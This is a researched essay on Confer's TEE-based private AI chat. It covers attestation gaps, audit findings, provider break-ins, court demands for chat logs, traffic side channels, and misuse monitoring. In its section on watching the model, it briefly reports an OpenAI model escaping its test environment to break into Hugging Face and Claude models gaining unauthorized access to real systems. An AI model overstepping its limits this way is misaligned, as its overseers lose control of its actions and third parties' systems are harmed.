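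Attestation would reveal that a proxy with this ability was running, but it might not reveal where the proxy sends prompts. If the destination address is in the image or the kernel command line, changing it changes the measurement, and anyone reading the release can see where prompts go. If the host supplies the address after the machine starts, the operator could redirect prompts without changing the measurement. Confer has not published where the proxy gets the address.

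Some AI services forward prompts without telling their customers. Researchers at the security company Dragos found that a router, a service that passes requests on to AI hosts, was quietly sending some of its traffic to a marketplace, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) in The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the programmers' forum. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

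Together also had a leak of prompts from requests in June and July 2026, according to its notice, which OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to. Nothing shows that Confer's users were affected, but if the proxy had forwarded their chats to Together, Confer's TEE could not have protected those chats there.

### What an audit might find

Confer does not appear to have published an independent audit or to offer a bug bounty, a standing reward for outsiders who report flaws. Other small services are little better. Miller wrote in November 2026 that the software these services share had received only one professional audit, the firm zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, which underlies NEAR AI's and Phala's private inference. Miller knew of no private inference provider with a bounty that covered the shared software.

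Trail of Bits' thorough audit of Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is the best available guide to what might be wrong in other systems. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational.

Several of the serious faults involved data that the measurement left out. WhatsApp's servers loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to run extra code inside the TEE, such as code that records every message, while the attestation still looked valid. The measurement also omitted the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. A malicious hypervisor could have used false tables to access memory that the TEE was supposed to protect.

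The client also accepted the security level reported by the firmware without checking it against AMD's certificate for the chip, which contains the correct level. Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker who had broken into old firmware could make it report a newer version.

WhatsApp's attestation reports also included nothing to show that they were fresh. Someone who broke into a TEE once and took its keys could have reused its old report indefinitely to collect messages on a fake server anywhere.

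Trail of Bits said other TEE services "are likely to replicate" subtle flaws like these. The table compares the eight serious findings with what is publicly known about Confer.

| Fault at WhatsApp | Meta's response | Confer |
|---|---|---|
| Settings loaded after the measurement | Strict limits on what they may contain | Not published |
| Hardware tables not measured | A bootloader that verifies them | Not published |
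| Firmware level taken on trust | Comparison with AMD's certificate, and a minimum level | No firmware check described |
| No proof that a report is fresh | A random value from the client's connection in each report | Quote names the handshake key, but how often that key changes is not published |
| Report not tied to Meta's own machines | Controls on which processors to trust | No such control described |
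| Outsiders unable to reproduce the image | Progress, but not full reproducibility | Reproducible build |
| Separate parts of the log not kept apart | Fixed at least partly | Client checks for a signed manifest in the log |
| GPU's attestation not verified | Fixed at least partly | Not published |

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in the published report.

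One of the minor findings was that WhatsApp's servers stored models as pickle files, a format that can contain executable code. This is relevant to Confer because its measurement may leave out the model weights. Someone who read Confer's image thought this omission was harmless to privacy as long as the weights were in a format that could not contain executable code. An auditor could check the format by looking at the files.

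Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can make private AI features possible, and that the faults lay in how Meta had built and deployed its system. Confer does well on reproducibility, which Meta found difficult. For most of the other rows, outsiders cannot tell whether Confer avoided the fault.

### The break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI

In November 2026, two services that sell private inference disclosed break-ins. One of them, Phala, appeared in the Dragos research on AI hosts. Between July and November, the researchers had sent about two million prompts containing links and passwords, and watched for anyone who used them. Each link or password was in only one prompt, so any use of it meant somebody had read that prompt.

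Attackers stole data from three hosts for months without any of them noticing. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, then removed three providers. It also took 125 endpoints off its list of those eligible for "Zero Data Retention", a promise not to store prompts. OpenRouter does not name the three providers, but Miller reports that Phala was apparently among them. Until 11 November, OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, which was most of Phala's traffic.

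Phala runs models only in TEEs, but the server that the attacker reached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. The attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. The case is therefore weaker evidence against the technology than it may appear. Steve Phillips, an open source developer, had already reported similar cases of Phala's live traffic passing through software in developer mode.

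Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. The largest of the three breaches suggests he is right about this kind of attack. The thief even got requests that the host had rejected before they reached a model, so Dragos concluded that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. In Confer's design, an intruder at that point would get only ciphertext. A client that checks attestation every time, as Confer's is supposed to, should also refuse a server in bypass mode, unless an approved release allowed that mode.

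Phala had disclosed a different failure in June in its *Security incident notice* (2026). A flaw in its cloud interface let an attacker change some customers' confidential virtual machines and add a script. The script may have read settings that the machines had already decrypted. Phala told the affected customers to replace the machines and the secrets stored in those settings.

NEAR AI used a TEE, but prompts were still exposed. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the break-in to a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran its models. According to Miller, NEAR AI had not set a password on SGLang's administrative functions, and a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outsider reach them. The intruder could run code inside the server and, on 8 November, could have read requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

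The intruder also took the account details of about 100 users, as well as chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed its Private Chat service's stored conversations or uploaded files.

NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software running inside. The isolation had worked as designed. A client that compared measurements could have found no mismatch, because the flawed program was the one NEAR AI had published.

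Confer uses vLLM instead of SGLang, but both do the same job and handle readable prompts, so a similar flaw in vLLM would be just as serious. As with a forged quote, an intruder could read live chats and any old ones that users continued, but not the rest of the stored history.

### Faults that outsiders can find

Supporters of open systems can reply that these failures came to light partly because so much was public. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that security experts have argued for decades against relying on secrecy about how a system works. NEAR AI publishes its configuration files, so Miller could show which setting was missing and how it was fixed. After a break-in at a closed service, customers mostly have to accept the company's explanation.

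NEAR AI's case also shows what volunteer reviewers can catch and what they can miss. Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August it noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside requests to them. It missed the two flaws that turned this weakness into a break-in.

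Volunteers took longer to find a flaw at Venice, which resells access to private models. An independent researcher known as KTibow found that Venice's format sent the key for encrypting the answer outside the protected part of the request. Venice's server handles that key, so an insider could substitute another one and read the answers. Volunteers had missed the problem in four reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller. Confer's Noise handshake should avoid this fault because the keys for both directions come from the same exchange.

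Automated tests help, but they cover only part of the system. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public page of test results, shows one Venice model passing seven of eight checks and another offering no attestation. The page also warns that passing the tests doesn't make a service private end to end.

Open code helps attackers too, and Miller describes a recent wave of AI-assisted exploits against AI hosts. But hiding the code would not have helped the providers in the Dragos study, whose customers had only a promise they could not check beforehand. In that study, an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its own models, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention". On balance the reply is convincing, but it supports Confer only to the extent that people examine its code. In Miller's examples,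 several people studied NEAR AI and Venice closely, while the public scrutiny of Confer consists mostly of forum comments from its first weeks.

### What Confer could publish

The client is the most urgent gap, because Confer controls it completely and nobody can see when it changes for one user. Confer could publish the client's source, put every version in a public log and adopt WEBCAT until browsers support WAICT. It could also answer the forum report about the proxy by listing every setting that the virtual machine accepts after startup and fixing the model server's address inside the measured image.

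An independent firm could then audit the client, the proxy and the image together, and Confer could publish the results, including any faults it had decided not to fix, as Meta did. A group independent of Confer would need to rebuild each release and post whether the measurements matched. If they matched and the auditors found no way for the operator to access a prompt, users would have good reason to believe they knew which code was reading their messages. A bug bounty would encourage people to keep looking for flaws that a matching measurement cannot reveal, like the one at NEAR AI.

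Researchers could also repeat the Dragos experiment on Confer by planting unique secrets in ordinary chats and waiting for someone to use them. Any use would prove that a prompt had leaked, even if the attestation checked out. The absence of any use would be weaker evidence that chats stayed private, since a careful spy could read a planted password and never try it.

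## What courts and onlookers could still obtain

Even if the chips resist every attack and the servers run only the published code, a court can still send Confer an order, and anyone watching a user's network can see that the user is using Confer. Confer promises that it cannot hand over chats, but that promise does not cover records about the chats or an order to change its software.

### What courts have done with readable chats

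The *New York Times* and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted users' conversations as evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI keep all of ChatGPT's output, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would, and the newspapers had suggested that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

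Within days, Wang rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider the order. OpenAI then objected, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and made the company break its commitment to let users decide what it kept. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

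OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI agreed to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the output of accounts linked to dozens of listed websites. OpenAI may therefore still have a chat that someone in Ohio deleted in July 2025.

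Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. She rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations involving the newspapers and produce only those, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats.

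In July, the newspapers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding its search tools (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also alleged that OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations to check for infringement itself, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026). These accusations come from one side, but nobody could make them about an operator that had only ciphertext.

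In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for a user's data. A suspect in a child abuse case had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. Investigators asked OpenAI for the name, address, payment details and other conversations of the person who had entered them. Confer could not answer a request based on a prompt's wording, because it cannot read the chats it would have to search.

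Courts can also make chats public. In February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured 27, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Victims, their families and the province sued OpenAI. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the shooter's ChatGPT conversations unsealed, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits what providers may disclose, but that argument failed, according to Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026).

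If a court gave Confer the same order that Wang gave OpenAI, Confer would have to save encrypted files that users thought they had deleted. Those files would be useless on their own, but if the police later got into a user's phone, they could decrypt chats the user had deleted months before.

### What Confer has

Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators need stronger legal authority to get more sensitive records from a provider. A subpoena, which usually requires no judge's approval, is enough for a subscriber's name, session times, network addresses and means of payment. Investigators need a court order for other account records and, in practice, a warrant for the content of messages. How the Act applies to chatbots is less settled, but American police would probably approach Confer the same way.

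The entries below are based on Confer's published design, sign-up process and App Store disclosures. Those for payments and network addresses are also based on how online services normally work.

| Data | What Confer has | What a court could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Readable: an email address or Google account, and the passkey's public key | The account details |
| Payment | Readable: whether and when the user subscribed | Subscription records from Confer, and the payer's name from Apple or the card company |
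| Times | Readable: when the client connects and when it saves a chat | A record of use, as far back as Confer keeps one |
| Sizes | Readable: the length of each encrypted file and message | The lengths of stored files, and of messages if Confer records them |
| Network address | Readable while the client is connected | Saved addresses, or an order to start saving them |
| Stored chats, files and memories | Encrypted with the user's keys | Ciphertext |
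| Live prompts and answers | Encrypted everywhere except inside the TEE | Nothing from past sessions, if the published software saves nothing |
| Passkey secret and root key | Never, if the client is honest | Nothing from Confer |

The readable records can matter in a dispute. Suppose the woman who asked Confer about resigning later sues her employer over an incident at work, and the employer's lawyers want to prove that she had planned to leave long before it. Confer could not tell them what she asked, but it might be able to tell them that she saved long chats on nine nights in a row, starting three weeks before the incident.

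Signal has much less data to hand over. When a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded user data in 2016, Signal could provide little more than the dates an account was created and last connected. It couldn't publish the demand until it challenged a gag order with the ACLU's help. Marlinspike was running Signal then, so he knows how to design a service that keeps almost no user data. But Confer needs more records because it stores chat histories, limits free use and charges members.

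Confer could delete its connection records quickly, but a court can order a company to stop deleting records or start collecting new ones. In 2021 Swiss authorities ordered the email company Proton to log the network address of an account used by French climate activists, which Proton did not normally do. Police used the address to identify a user. The contents of the emails stayed encrypted.

### Orders to change the software

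Wang's preservation order already required OpenAI to create separate data tables for chats it used to destroy, which went beyond handing over existing records. But OpenAI could read those chats anyway, whereas Confer would have to break its own protection to give a court a user's future prompts.

American courts have not settled whether they can force a company to help defeat its own security. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI make unlimited guesses at the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew its request after someone else got into the phone. That winter, another magistrate judge, in Brooklyn, rejected a similar demand in a drug case. No appeals court ruled in either dispute.

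British law is clearer and requires more secrecy. The government can give a company a notice requiring it to maintain the ability to provide data, and the company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one. Apple reportedly received such a notice about encrypted iCloud backups in early 2025. That February, it stopped offering new British users the strongest protection for those backups.

Outsiders would see different things depending on which part of Confer the court wanted changed. If a court ordered Confer to change the server image to copy one user's prompts, Confer would have to sign the new image and publish it in the transparency log, or that user's client would not connect. Confer could route only that user to the altered server, but everyone could still see the log entry. Anyone who rebuilt that release would find either the copying code or a measurement that did not match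 the source.

The log entry would not mention the court or the woman, and a gag order could forbid Confer's staff to explain it.

The log would not show other changes, such as saving network addresses on the ordinary web servers, keeping ciphertext that users had deleted, or attaching equipment to a server's memory. It probably would not show a web page altered to deceive users either, so a well-advised prosecutor would ask for a change to the page rather than to the image.

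In 2007 Wired reported that Hushmail, a Canadian company selling encrypted email, had given investigators 12 CDs of readable messages from three accounts under a court order. Hushmail offered a convenient version in which users typed their passphrase into a web page and the company's server did the encryption. The server briefly held the passphrase, so the company could capture it. A changed Confer page could capture a user's root key in much the same way.

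### The user's own device

Police who can unlock a user's phone can read the whole stored chat history without Confer's help, because the app on the phone can decrypt it. The fingerprint or face that unlocks the phone may also unlock the passkey.

American police generally need a warrant to search a phone, but courts disagree on whether officers can make its owner unlock it. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California allowed officers to force a man's thumb onto his phone, reasoning that this required no thought from him. In January 2025 the appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that compelling a suspect to unlock a phone with his thumbprint violated his right not to incriminate himself. A PIN gives users somewhat stronger legal protection than a thumbprint in the United States, but in Britain people can be imprisoned for refusing a lawful demand for a key.

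Confer's stored history makes it more exposed to a phone search than WhatsApp's Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire say Incognito chats disappear when the user leaves them, so a later search should find nothing.

### Words that leave in a web search

Web searches take part of a chat outside the TEE. In the Privacy Guides thread *Confer*, one early user wondered how Marlinspike had made the searches private, since the posts did not explain this.

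If Confer's servers send the queries, the search company probably sees Confer's address instead of the user's. That hides the user only if the query itself doesn't identify them. A search for notice periods in Oregon could come from anyone, but one that includes the woman's job title and employer could identify her. A court could also ask both companies for their records and match the time of a search to the accounts connected to Confer at that moment.

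Tinfoil, which offers a similar private service, has published how it handles searches. Each search runs inside its TEE, which connects directly to the search company, so Tinfoil cannot read the query. The TEE uses the same Tinfoil key for all users. Tinfoil says it aims to include only what the search needs in each query. It also says the search company, Exa, promises to retain no data, and it offers an optional filter that removes personal identifiers from queries. The filter can miss details that identify someone only in combination, and Exa's promise is an ordinary contract of the kind Confer was designed to avoid relying on.

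WhatsApp does not link searches to the user's identity and lets people turn web search off. Confer could do the same, or it could show users each query and ask before sending it. Showing the query would slow the chat down, but it is the only one of these measures that lets users judge what each search would reveal.

### Guessing topics from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not how much data is moving or when. Chatbots make this worse by sending an answer a token at a time, as the model produces it. Suppose Confer's model answers "Ask for a raise", and the proxy sends its four tokens, which have 3, 4, 2 and 6 characters including spaces, in four separate messages. The Noise protocol adds 16 bytes to each, so the encrypted messages have 19, 20, 18 and 22 bytes. Someone who sees those sizes can subtract 16 from each to get the length of every token.

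In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to guess answers from such lengths. They reconstructed 29% of the answers accurately and identified the topic of 55%. Several companies then started padding their messages or sending tokens in groups.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, went on to show in *Whisper Leak* that the sizes and timing of the traffic can reveal a topic even when nobody can recover the text. They trained classifiers to pick out conversations on a sensitive subject, money laundering, from unrelated ones. They tested 28 models from major providers, and often scored above 98% on a measure that combines two quantities:

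```
precision = correctly flagged chats / all flagged chats
recall    = correctly flagged chats / all chats on the topic
```

The researchers also considered a watcher looking for one sensitive chat among 10,000 others. For many of the models, they reached 100% precision with 5–20% recall. On a network carrying a million chats, 100 of them on the topic, the watcher would flag between 5 and 20 people, all correctly. Most people asking about the topic would escape notice, but this could be enough for a government that wanted a few names to investigate further. In these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and trained on each model's traffic, so a watcher would do worse with a topic or model it had not prepared for.

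McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding varies the message sizes, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection adds dummy messages. In the example above, batching would replace the four messages with one of 31 bytes. Each defence made the classifier less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Padding and dummy messages also use more data, and batching makes the answer appear in bursts. OpenAI and Microsoft chose to add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer.

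The Noise specification recommends that applications leave room for padding, but Noise does not add it automatically. Confer does not appear to have published whether it pads or batches its answers. The user's internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi could record the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. A court could order Confer to do the same, because its web servers receive the messages together with the account they belong to. Investigators could then try to identify topics from those records without any change to the image or the web page.

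### Hiding who is asking

A court cannot find out from a service who sent a request if the service cannot identify the sender. Apple's Private Cloud Compute therefore separates the user's identity from the request in two ways.

The first is a relay. The device sends its encrypted request through another company, which sees the user's network address but cannot read the request. Apple's servers then receive the request without the address.

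Apple still has to check that the request comes from an eligible device and limit how many it sends. For this it uses blind signatures, which let a company sign a token without seeing it. In this toy version Apple publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret, and every result is the remainder after division by 33:

```
device:  chooses token 5 and blinding number 2
         sends 5 × 2³ = 40           → 7
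Apple:   signs it with 7: 7⁷         → 28
device:  removes the blinding: 28 ÷ 2 = 14
later:   checks the signature: 14³   → 5
```

When Apple signs, it knows who the user is but sees only 7 and 28. When the device later redeems the token, Apple sees 5 and 14 and can verify the signature with its public numbers. It cannot match the token to the earlier signing, because a different token with a different blinding number could also have produced the 7.

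Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined how Apple's devices use these tokens. Each device first gets a long-lasting token, then uses it to collect single-use tokens through the relay. They found that the single-use tokens carry extra data that ties them to the long-lasting one. Anyone with both tokens and that data could tell which requests came from the same device, though Apple gives all three only to the machine that processes the request. Other faults mattered more for preventing abuse than for privacy. For example, the researchers could use a "one-time" token two to five times, and tokens from one Mac worked on another.

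WhatsApp's system also uses anonymous credentials and a relay, which is run by the company Fastly. Christakis and Swire report that the security firm NCC Group identified a remaining risk that Meta and Fastly could pool what they know. Dittmar and colleagues make the same point about Apple and its relay. A court with power over both a provider and its relay operator could order them to pool their information from then on, but it would get nothing about past requests if neither had kept logs.

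Confer appears to have neither a relay nor anonymous tokens. A user can hide their network address with a VPN or Tor, but each request still belongs to an account with an email address. Confer could copy Apple's approach by giving each account a daily supply of blind tokens for questions to the model. This would also let Confer enforce the limits on free use.

Confer's stored history would make it harder to keep requests anonymous than it is for Apple or WhatsApp, because the client uploads the encrypted chat to the user's account after the answer arrives. If an anonymous request ended at 21:04:10 and one account saved a file of the right size a second later, Confer could guess who had asked. To prevent that, the client would have to delay and pad its uploads, and a user who closed the laptop too soon might lose the latest messages.

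### What a real demand would reveal

The best test of Confer's claim would be a published legal demand and Confer's full reply, like the one Signal released in 2016. No such demand appears to have become public. A reply containing an email address, some dates and ciphertext would support the promise about chats and show which other records Confer keeps and for how long. If Confer regularly published counts of legal demands, users could also see how often it receives them.

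Without going to court or needing Confer's cooperation, researchers can record their own encrypted traffic with Confer and test whether its sizes and timing reveal the topics. For searches, they would need Confer to say which company receives the queries, what in them identifies the user, and how long that company keeps them.

Orders to change the software are harder to test. An appeals court could rule on whether judges may compel such changes, but its ruling would bind only courts in its jurisdiction. A public log covering the web page as well as the servers would protect users in more countries, because any code Confer changed under a secret order would appear in the log.

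## Whether misuse can be stopped when nobody reads the chats

If Confer's design works, its staff can't read anyone's chats, including a fraudster's. Companies that can read chats use their access to find and remove people who misuse their models.

### How the large providers look for misuse

Software does most of the monitoring by scoring conversations for signs of fraud, hacking, violence and other banned uses, and staff look at some of the worst. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company detects a user who is planning to harm someone else, a small trained team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may tell the police. Under that policy, it did not report users who were at risk of harming themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

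Providers also keep chats for a while so they can review them later. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, when other companies build OpenAI's models into their products, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these logs may contain prompts and responses.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. The share of all bans that were mistaken could be higher or lower, since most banned users never appealed.

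Both companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, which has no figure for how often OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

### The case for looking

The labs publish reports on the misuse they find. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, one of which tried to smear Japan's prime minister. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) recounts that some of the fraudsters had posed as law firms or US officials. Anthropic has published a report on what it calls the first known espionage campaign in which AI directed the hacking. The victim of a romance scam usually doesn't know that a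 chatbot wrote the letters, so its provider may be the only party able to notice.

These reports show that monitoring finds real offenders. They are weaker evidence that monitoring prevents harm, because the companies choose which cases to publish and a banned scammer can move to another service.

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, its September 2026 announcement of a new monitoring scheme, Anthropic also argues that the most sophisticated attackers split their work into many tasks across several sessions and accounts. A program that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will therefore miss them. Anthropic adds that thieves using a company's stolen login are hard to detect without a record of normal use.

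The best-known case of a provider seeing warning signs before violence is the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI concluded that the activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat. It banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

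OpenAI later disclosed that the shooter had a second ChatGPT account. An OpenAI executive said the company "would refer the account banned in June 2025" to the police if it found that account today (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*). Altman apologized to the town in April.

Detection worked in this case, but the decisions that followed failed. If the shooter had used Confer, its staff would not have seen the chats and so could not have decided whether to call the police. An earlier call might have brought officers to the shooter's door before the attack, though nobody knows what they would have found or been able to do eight months ahead.

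Reporting more people can also cause harm. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson, quotes the statement. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national rule on when companies must report a user.

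No rule will be easy to set, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a provider screens 10 million people, 10 of whom are planning an attack. Its software catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000:

```
attackers flagged         9
innocent people flagged   9,999,990 / 10,000 ≈ 1,000
share who are attackers   9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%
```

Reviewers would have to read about a thousand innocent people's chats to find nine attackers. If they passed every doubtful case to the police, officers would visit many innocent people's homes. The figures are invented, but any search for something this rare has the same problem.

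### Marlinspike's objection

Marlinspike objects to companies scoring users' activity at all. He told Cowen in October 2026 that companies rate everything users do for "badness" and send the worst to human reviewers. He thinks they are building a surveillance system "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history", as Constantin quotes him.

He is probably right about efficiency. Wiretaps once needed a person to listen, but a model can process every chat at little expense. Whether "larger" is right is harder to judge, because it depends on whether scoring a chat with software counts as surveillance when no person reads it.

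In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of chats, 620 for other records and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service as big as ChatGPT, and they are evidence against the idea that the police already browse people's chats at will.

But Marlinspike also worries about what the system makes possible, and what happened after the Tumbler Ridge shooting partly supports him. Within weeks, Canada's justice minister warned OpenAI that the government would make changes if the company did not, and OpenAI lowered its threshold for calling the police. That may well have been the right decision, but it also shows how quickly a provider that can read chats can change what it does with them.

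Some crimes on a private service will go unnoticed. The introduction to *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's interview with Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, says that illegal activity almost certainly takes place on Signal without her knowledge. Marlinspike accepts this drawback when he argues that law enforcement should stay imperfect.

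### Watching the model instead

Marlinspike suggests that labs instead train narrow models, each able to spot one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general models people talk to. Cowen asked whether AI watching AI really counted, and mentioned an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Marlinspike said it did count.

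Before a release, the narrow models can check the general model's answers to invented conversations without reading any user's chat. During real use, they would have to read live answers, which reveal most of what users asked. That would be surveillance of users again, unless the checking took place inside a TEE and reported nothing about them.

The table assumes the first arrangement, checks before release.

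| Harm | Whether checking the model would catch it |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a computer that its user never mentioned | Yes, if the model shows the tendency in tests |
| A model gives dangerous help that it should refuse | Often, if testers try similar requests |
| A model encourages a user's violent plans | Often, for the same reason |
| A fraudster orders a hundred polite letters | No, because each letter is a normal answer |
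| Someone describes a planned attack and the model responds well | No |
| A thief uses a company's stolen login | No |
| Someone uploads an image of child abuse | No |

Misbehaving models (the first row) are a real and growing problem. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Scoring users for bad intentions would be a poor way to find such faults, because the user may have done nothing wrong. Marlinspike's proposal addresses this problem well, but it doesn't replace looking for people who misuse a model that is behaving normally.

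Tumbler Ridge may have involved both problems. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine *Mother Jones* reported in September on alleged conversations in which ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to protect the shooter's victims. The magazine did not describe its sources. If the account is accurate, better tests of the model might have found the fault before the shooter did, but they would not have identified the shooter.

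### Refusals and checks inside the TEE

The simplest protection that needs no human reader is a model that refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish fiction, history or fear about the news from a conversation that is turning into a threat. Refusals work equally well in a TEE because only the user sees them. But the user can keep trying, and on a fully private service nobody would notice the attempts. Confer also depends on the training that other companies gave its open-weight models, unless it has trained them further.

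An operator could add a second program to the TEE that reads each exchange and blocks harmful ones. If this program were part of the image, the measurement would cover it, so outsiders could read its rules and confirm that it sent nothing out. On Confer, such a program could read only what the client sends with each question, because the server has no readable history to compare it with.

The program could also report to the operator that an account had broken a rule and needed to be closed. This would reveal very little about the chat, but it would make mistakes harder to correct. An operator that can read chats can review them when a user appeals, while Confer would have to rely on the program's decision or ask the user to share the conversation.

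### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's version for businesses goes further by looking for patterns across many chats. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced it in August as Private Safety Processing. It is meant to preserve OpenAI's promise of zero data retention to some business customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that Anthropic had by then begun requiring businesses that wanted its newest models to let it keep data for 30 days.

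Private Safety Processing keeps the chats in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine related chats together. When they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, and the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can then restrict the account without its staff reading the chats, and the customer can share the relevant ones if it wants to appeal.

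Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, and people review them. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep the chats in encrypted logs that its staff don't review unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep flagged chats and have people read them.

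Even a narrow signal reveals something about a chat. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note that Private Safety Processing limits what each review can disclose but leaves open how much many reviews disclose together. If each review can send one of 32 possible signals, it can convey at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, about as much as one letter of the alphabet. A hundred reviews could then convey about a hundred letters. Software that works as intended and nearly always reports "no problem" would reveal far less, but software designed to leak could send all 5 bits in every review.

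In its August announcement, OpenAI promises that its personnel won't see the content, while Confer's client checks the software. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), OpenAI has since combined the two ideas by selling businesses Private Safety Processing alongside the private inference service it began testing in November.

### Alerts that go to the customer

Under Anthropic's scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can store its employees' and agents' chats with the model in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen logins. It alerts the business's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review what it finds. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme gradually from the autumn of 2026. Until then, eligible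 customers could use its Fable 5 and 5.1 models without the 30-day storage.

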